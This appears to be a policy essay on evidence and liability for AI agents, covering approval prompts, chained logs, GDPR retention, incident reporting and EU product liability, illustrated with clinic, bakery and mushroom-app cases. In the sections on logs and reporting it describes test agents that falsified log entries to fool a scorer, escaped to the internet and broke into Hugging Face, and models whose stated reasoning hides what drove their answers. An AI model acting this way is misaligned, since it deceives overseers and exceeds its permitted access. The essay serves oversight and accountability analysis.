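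*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble involving agents and people's files, and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports from Anthropic's data that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each step.

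A careful person can also approve something harmful if the request leaves out the context. Suppose the clinic's agent asks on Monday to save the patient list in a folder, and on Tuesday to share that folder with a laboratory. Both requests look ordinary, but the second gives the laboratory the whole list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with this problem and cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

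Automatic reviewers would reduce the number of requests, but they create another gap in accountability. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of the field, found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer they can hardly control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which such reviewers missed some excessive actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. If a reviewer wrongly allows a payment, the log will show that a model approved it, but the customer and the software firm can still argue about who was responsible.

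### Why a log can be wrong

A complete log is still weak evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7 percent. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it says it may have missed less obvious ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

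OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed it, but can't rule it out.

An agent's stated reasons are a separate kind of evidence, and they may not be its real ones. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint usually still read well.

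The reasoning in the Hugging Face case was probably more reliable than that, because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scoring program even as they tried to falsify their actions. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. Such training might teach models to write whatever a grader rewards. If developers stop avoiding it, investigators will lose some of their best evidence.

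Shared accounts can also hide who did what. Before July, OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for an internal service, so the service's log alone could show that one of them had done something but not which one. The agents' message board had a similar problem because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is. At least one agent also acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

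### What a chain of entries can prove

The clinic's log is chained, meaning that each entry carries a code that depends on the earlier entries, so later changes can be detected. As a simplified example, suppose the log contains three payments and starts from the code 500. For each payment, the program multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the amount in euros, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. If the first payment is €140, the first code is the remainder of 15,640 divided by 997, which is 685.

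| Entry | Payment in the original log | Code | Payment after someone changes entry 1 | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 euros | 685 | 410 euros | 955 |
| 2 | 60 euros | 358 | 60 euros | 752 |
| 3 | 95 euros | 226 | 95 euros | 476 |

A forger who recalculates all three codes makes the log consistent again, but its final code is now 476, so anyone who wrote down 226 beforehand can tell that the log was changed. Removing or reordering entries also changes the final code. Real systems use a much stronger calculation, such as SHA-256, because with this one a forger could easily find other payments that also produce 226.

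The chain protects an entry only after the program writes it, so it would have preserved METR's misleading "SPOOFTEST" entry unchanged. The better protection against false entries is to have the log written by a system the agent cannot reach, and to compare the log with records that somebody else holds, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. For shared accounts, each agent needs its own key, issued by the organisation that runs it and stored where other agents can't read it. Neither measure shows whether a person who approved a payment had read the request.

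### Keeping records and deleting them

A log detailed enough to settle disputes usually contains a lot of personal information. If the clinic's agent handles 300 patient messages a day and its log copies them in full, the log will hold 54,000 messages after six months. The GDPR prohibits the clinic from keeping personal data longer than it needs, so the clinic must decide which parts of the log to keep and for how long.

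Keeping logs as evidence can conflict with deleting them to protect privacy, as a US lawsuit against OpenAI showed. The New York Times sued the company in 2023 for training on its articles, and wanted evidence that ChatGPT users were getting its journalism for free. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users, but not business customers on the Enterprise plan.

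The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a different set of logs, 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026, giving weight to the removal of those details and to the court's limits on who could see the chats. But people often describe their own circumstances in a chat, so removing names may not make every chat anonymous.

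A European user who had asked for erasure would have had a reasonable complaint. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure if it needs the data to defend itself against legal claims, or if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, which an American order does not satisfy. The exception for legal claims fits particular chats that matter to the case much better than everybody's chats. A narrower order, limited to a sample or to chats that mentioned the newspapers, would have caused less conflict.

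Deleting an entry from a chained log breaks the chain. A clinic can delete a message's text without breaking the chain if it stores the text separately and puts only the message's code in the log. The program should add a random number to each message before calculating its code, and delete that number with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as a request to cancel an appointment, and check whether its code matched. After deleting the text, the clinic could prove that it had received a message but not what the message said. If it had deleted the email that tricked the office manager into approving a fraudster's account, it would struggle to show that she had been deceived. It should therefore stop deleting records relevant to a dispute as soon as it learns of the dispute.

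The conflict is much smaller for a developer's own tests, which contain few private conversations. METR's last visit to OpenAI began on 15 August, 33 days after the end of the period it was investigating. If OpenAI had deleted all its test logs after 30 days, the logs from that period would have been gone before METR arrived. Lawmakers could reasonably require developers to keep test records for years and customers' chats for a much shorter time.

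Outsiders' evidence depends on other people's deletion rules. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They restored many deleted pages from the sites' edit histories, but some are permanently lost. Without OpenAI's internal records, they could only guess at the agents' motives.

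### Incidents that nobody has to report

Good records are of little use to a regulator who never hears about the event. The AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which it defines by the harm that results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

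The duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit this list well. Nobody was hurt, and the company reported access to a limited set of internal data and credentials. A regulator could argue that the intrusion seriously harmed property, or that it exposed personal data and so infringed a fundamental right, but neither is obvious. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also raises doubt about whether European reporting rules cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but METR attributes only about 5 percent of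 the agents to it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. That would fit the Hugging Face attack better, though it is unclear whether the promise covers an unreleased research model.

California's SB 53 has similar gaps. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents tried to falsify their records, and the test wasn't designed to provoke that. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the catastrophic risk. OpenAI also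 hasn't published how many operations it used to train the research model, so it's unclear whether the law covers that model. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the newspaper that reporting such incidents is "still voluntary" and that Congress should make it mandatory. He is largely right about this incident, although state and EU law require some reports.

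The events of May and June are a stronger argument for changing the rules. Agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, but no outsider had been harmed, so a duty that depends on harm would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. EU aviation rules require pilots and airlines to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if no harm resulted, usually within 72 hours. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent gets past a control that its developer relied on to contain it. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, so the rule would need a threshold, such as access to outside systems or administrator accounts.

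Someone also has to investigate the reports, and METR proposes independent investigations after serious misbehavior by agents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to deceive people, then look for the cause in the models' training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI.

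## What product liability covers and where it stops

Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't compensate the people it harmed, who usually have to sue. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to software across the EU. It covers products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive that left courts unsure whether software was a product.

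Products already on the market stay under the old directive, even if they injure someone in 2028. The clinic's agent was already taking bookings on 1 December, so the new rules will apply to it only if the software firm later modifies it substantially, which the law treats as marketing a new product. The cases below assume instead that the firm launches the agent in January 2027.

### What a claimant has to prove

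A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), AI systems count as software, whether customers install them or use them over a network. The provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer.

Claims can cover only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Oddly, this means that a translator can claim if a faulty agent ruins a laptop she uses both for work and privately, but not if it wipes a file she uses for both.

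A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and whether the product can keep learning. A company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable mistake in its terms. But a product isn't defective just because it caused harm or because a better version came out later. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that some software errors are unavoidable, so judges will have to decide how many the public must accept. Whether judges may weigh the cost of a safer design is also unsettled.

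The maker of a kettle is normally liable only for defects that existed when it sold the kettle. A software company that can still supply updates is treated as still controlling its product, so it remains responsible for longer. If it switches its AI agent to a new model and the change makes the agent unsafe, the company is liable even if the earlier version worked well. It is also liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but not for a customer's failure to install one. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024), Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected to this idea of control because customers use software in so many different ways.

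Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control could not have revealed the defect. AI developers will probably use this defense often, since their models do things that nobody predicted. The preamble weakens the defense, however, by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Countries can also restrict the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while nine other countries have kept it.

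### Which countries have passed the law

Every member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December. In an August 2026 update, Freeman and colleagues listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so, and eight other countries as having published bills. Germany was one of the eight, and its Bundestag scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The bill passed, and the new rules apply there to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

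Other member states are late. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Ireland's government had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. Someone injured in Dublin can't rely on it directly against a software firm until Ireland passes its own law. Irish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

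### An injured patient

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic on a Friday evening to say that her calf is swollen and painful, and asks to move her Monday appointment to a later date. The agent offers her a slot three weeks later, confirms it, and tells nobody about the calf. Ten days later a blood clot travels from her leg to her lungs. She survives but misses four months of work.

She can claim her medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. The obvious defendant is the software firm. She would argue that patients often mention symptoms when they write to a clinic, so the public is entitled to expect a clinic's booking agent to pass such messages to a person. The firm might reply that it told clinics in its instructions not to use the agent for medical questions. This reply is weak because the use was foreseeable and a warning doesn't make an unsafe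 product safe.

The European Law Institute considers a hospital that uses another company's AI to look for cancer and misses a tumour. The AI is a product when a court judges its developer, but the hospital provides a service. The clinic would also be providing a service, so the patient would have to prove under national law that it fell below professional standards, as IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* explains. However, anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their own name on it is liable as one, which could include a clinic that introduces the agent to patients as its own invention.

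If the clinic had also been careless, for example by switching off a feature that forwards worrying messages to a nurse, the software firm would still owe the patient full compensation for a defect that contributed to her injury. Her own carelessness could reduce the amount. If the agent had told her to call a doctor at once and she had ignored it, the firm would have a good argument for paying less.

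She could also sue the company that developed the model, because the model is a component of the agent. She would have to show that the model was defective and that this made the agent defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the software firm's design of the agent, for instance because the firm gave the model no way to alert a nurse.

### How a log becomes evidence

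The patient has her own message and the agent's reply, but not the firm's records. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the firm to disclose them once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The order could cover the log entries for her message, the firm's test results for similar messages, and other clinics' complaints. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends the hearing.

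Article 10 then makes it easier for her to prove her case. In each situation below, the court presumes something in her favor unless the firm disproves it.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
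| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she can't prove, or both |

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proving her case is hard. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cannon" because it is hard to predict how national courts will apply it.

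The log can help either side. If it shows that the agent classified the message as routine, the patient has strong evidence of a defect. If it shows that the agent forwarded the message to a nurse who never opened it, the firm has a good defense and the patient's better claim is against the clinic. A firm that believes in its product therefore has a reason to keep detailed records.

A firm with a bad product may prefer to keep no logs, since Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has and the firm would then have little to disclose. The preamble partly addresses this by applying the presumption of defect to a product that lacks a logging function required by law. But the AI Act requires no logs from a booking agent, so the patient would have to argue that the missing log made it excessively difficult to prove her case. That argument seems reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judge.

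Article 9 also applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. If the patient sues the software firm but the clinic holds the useful record, national law decides whether she can get it. Germany has extended disclosure to the authorities that monitor product safety, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a statement by one of the governing parties. Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing to disclose it.

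At a hearing reported in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a German consumer federation wanted a right to see evidence before suing. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little need for one. He expects companies to show their evidence early, because they know a court could order it and because evidence in their favor may deter a hopeless claim. His reasoning fits a company whose log supports its defense, but other companies have every reason to wait, and the patient then has to decide whether to pay a lawyer before she knows what the log contains.

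### A mistaken payment

A bakery with four employees, run as a limited company, uses a similar agent to pay its suppliers. The agent misreads an invoice and sends 4,800 euros to the wrong company, which has since gone bankrupt.

The bakery can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The owner couldn't claim even if she ran the business in her own name, because the loss didn't result from injury or property damage, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

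The bakery's best remedy is probably its contract with the software firm, but contracts for cheap software usually limit what the supplier has to pay. If the agent costs 30 euros a month and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, the bakery recovers only 360 euros of its 4,800-euro loss. The directive forbids such limits on claims that it covers, but it doesn't cover this contract claim. National law may strike down an unfair limit, though more readily for consumers than for businesses. The bank would have to refund an unauthorised payment, but it could argue that the bakery authorised this one by giving the agent access to its account.

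Agents now on sale are much more likely to make mistaken payments than to cause physical injuries, so this is probably the directive's most important gap for their ordinary users.

### A tool built on free weights

A small company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on 40,000 pictures to make an app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs. The app tells a hiker that a death cap is edible. He eats it and needs a liver transplant.

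His claim against the app's maker is strong, though the maker might argue that it only supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In Krone (2021), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed a harmful health tip. The European Law Institute would apply that reasoning to software that only displays somebody else's text, but not to software that generates its own answer. On that view, the app is a product and its maker is liable.

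Whether the hiker can also sue the model's developer depends first on why it released the weights. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the model for research, the app's maker alone would be liable. A company that gives the weights away to attract customers to its paid services would have more trouble claiming the exemption, because supplying a free product can still be commercial. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial actors a reason to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse.

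Open-weight models also fit the exemption badly. The directive's preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Weights are not source code, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that leading developers release them under their own licenses. It also reports that there is no settled view on whether open-source principles can govern weights. A comparison by the European Commission's website Interoperable Europe shows that the AI Act's open-source exemption expressly mentions weights, whereas the directive's preamble refers only to source code.

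The directive doesn't define software, so it is unclear whether a weights file counts as software. The file contains only numbers and does nothing until a program runs it, which makes it look like information, which the directive excludes. But those numbers determine nearly everything the program does. The case for treating the file as software seems stronger, because the reason for excluding information hardly applies to a file that users can't read for its content as they would a book.

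The hiker's claim may not depend on whether weights count as software. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product, so the weights inside the app can be a defective component either way. The question matters much more for someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home, because there is no finished app to sue over.

The further training gives the developer another defense. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could qualify. Where no safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way its maker hadn't foreseen and increases the risk, regardless of how much computing power it used.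 A few hours of training could therefore make the app company responsible for the model, even though so small a run wouldn't count under the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models.

### A model still under test

Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the directive even if OpenAI's test agents had broken into its systems in Europe after 9 December. Companies can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover the unauthorised access or stolen credentials that Hugging Face reported.

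Suppose instead that the agents had deleted a hobbyist's private photographs from a storage service. She is a natural person and her data is covered, but a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. She could cite Veedfald, an older case in which the Court of Justice held a hospital operator responsible for a defective fluid that it had made for its own use and never sold. The European Law Institute thinks similar reasoning could cover software that a company develops for its own services, but considers this uncertain. A developer would reply that testing comes before use, and a test on American servers would probably fall outside the directive anyway.

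She would have a better claim against the storage service. If its security was weaker than the public is entitled to expect, its operator is liable for the lost photographs, and the directive doesn't reduce that liability even if an attacker exploited the weakness. The operator could therefore have to compensate its users while the developer of the attacking model owed them nothing under the directive. The users could still sue the developer for negligence under national law, but they would have to prove that it was careless.

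### Other harms outside the directive

Several likely kinds of harm from AI also fall outside the directive, although other laws cover some of them.

| What happens | Why the directive doesn't help | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's agent sends a patient's test results to a stranger | A privacy breach alone is not covered damage | Compensation under the GDPR |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her sex | Discrimination alone is not covered damage | Equality law |
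| A chatbot's bad career advice costs someone a job | The loss is purely financial | Contract or negligence, both difficult |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | The claimant is a company and the data is professional | Contract |

The directive also hardly affects the companies that supply computing power. A cloud company that rents out chips for a training run contributes no part of the finished agent. If it hosts the agent, its service may count as a component, so it could be liable for an injury caused by an outage, but not for one caused by the model's mistake. It is less clear whether data suppliers could be liable, because information isn't a product but a component can be any intangible item.

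### Proposals in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as people, for any damage that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The bakery would still have had to prove that the software firm was careless, and national law would have decided whether it could recover a purely financial loss.

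The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face revived the argument. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

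Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act fines companies but doesn't compensate victims. Reviving the old proposal would also do less than its supporters suggest. It would not make developers strictly liable for their tests, so van Sparrentak's idea would need a new text. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, is among those who see gaps in the law (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

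Member states can legislate on fault-based claims themselves. Italy's AI law of September 2025 required the government to protect people harmed by AI, including through rules on who has to prove what. Such rules could help the bakery or the hobbyist, but companies would then face different rules in each country.

The United Kingdom is considering a change much like the EU's. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's strict liability law. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, after which the government will decide whether to legislate. British companies that sell software in the EU will be subject to the EU directive even if the UK does not change its law.

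### Products and services in American courts

Liability law in the United States differs from state to state. A claimant usually has to prove negligence against a company that provided a service, but can often rely on strict liability against a company that sold a product. An influential 1998 summary of the law defines products as tangible goods, but courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, according to the European Law Institute.

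Lawsuits over chatbots have tested the limits of product liability. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. OpenAI has argued that he misused the product. A European court would ask whether the misuse was foreseeable.

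Claims against social media companies have progressed further in court. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn a young user. A federal law often protects social media companies from liability for what other people post. It is less likely to protect a chatbot company, because the company's own model writes the answers.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. It would let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January.

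On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That sounds more like a claim of carelessness than of a defective product. A state can also act for the public without having been injured itself, which avoids the obstacle a company would face under the EU directive. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

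### Whether liability and insurance could be enough

Some people would rely on liability and leave most of the technology unregulated. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows better than any regulator how to do so. If a safeguard costs 50,000 euros a year and prevents injuries that would cost 200,000, the company will buy it even if no law requires it. An insurer can check the company's precautions and charge careless firms more. Contracts can divide the cost among the model's developer, the software firm and the clinic.

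The contracts may not divide the compensation fairly. The injured patient can demand the whole sum from the software firm, which then has to recover the developer's share. If the developer gave the weights away under a license that excludes all liability, the firm may recover nothing. The directive lets manufacturers agree not to pass claims back to small companies that supply their software components. Bertuzzi warns that large AI companies may demand that much smaller customers give them the same protection.

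In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers may become more confident about covering it as they collect data on claims, but they have little evidence for estimating the risk of accidents that have never happened.

Liability works worst when the harm would cost more than the company is worth. Take a developer worth 10 million euros whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a billion euros of damage. The expected harm is a million euros a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for 100,000 euros is well worth it for society. But the developer can lose at most its 10 million, so its own expected loss is only 10,000 euros a year, and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

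Compulsory insurance would strengthen the incentive to buy the safeguard. If the law required cover of 200 million euros, the expected payout would be 200,000 euros a year, and an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge at least that, which is more than the safeguard costs. This only works if insurers can estimate the risk and pay the claims, and they probably could do neither for an engineered pandemic.

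The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large to insure. A developer whose test agents caused 100,000 euros of damage might have to pay many millions if the same failure could have shut down a hospital network. This would make companies care about near misses, but only if a small accident comes before the disaster and a court can judge how much worse it might have been. The EU directive provides only for compensation, so it would not allow such an award.

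The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover anything because the liable company is insolvent. At the German hearing, the consumer federation suggested a fund like the one that protects customers of bankrupt travel companies, if experience showed a need. Such a fund could help the hiker if the app's maker went out of business. It would not prevent a disaster, and it could not cover one that cost more than the whole industry could afford.
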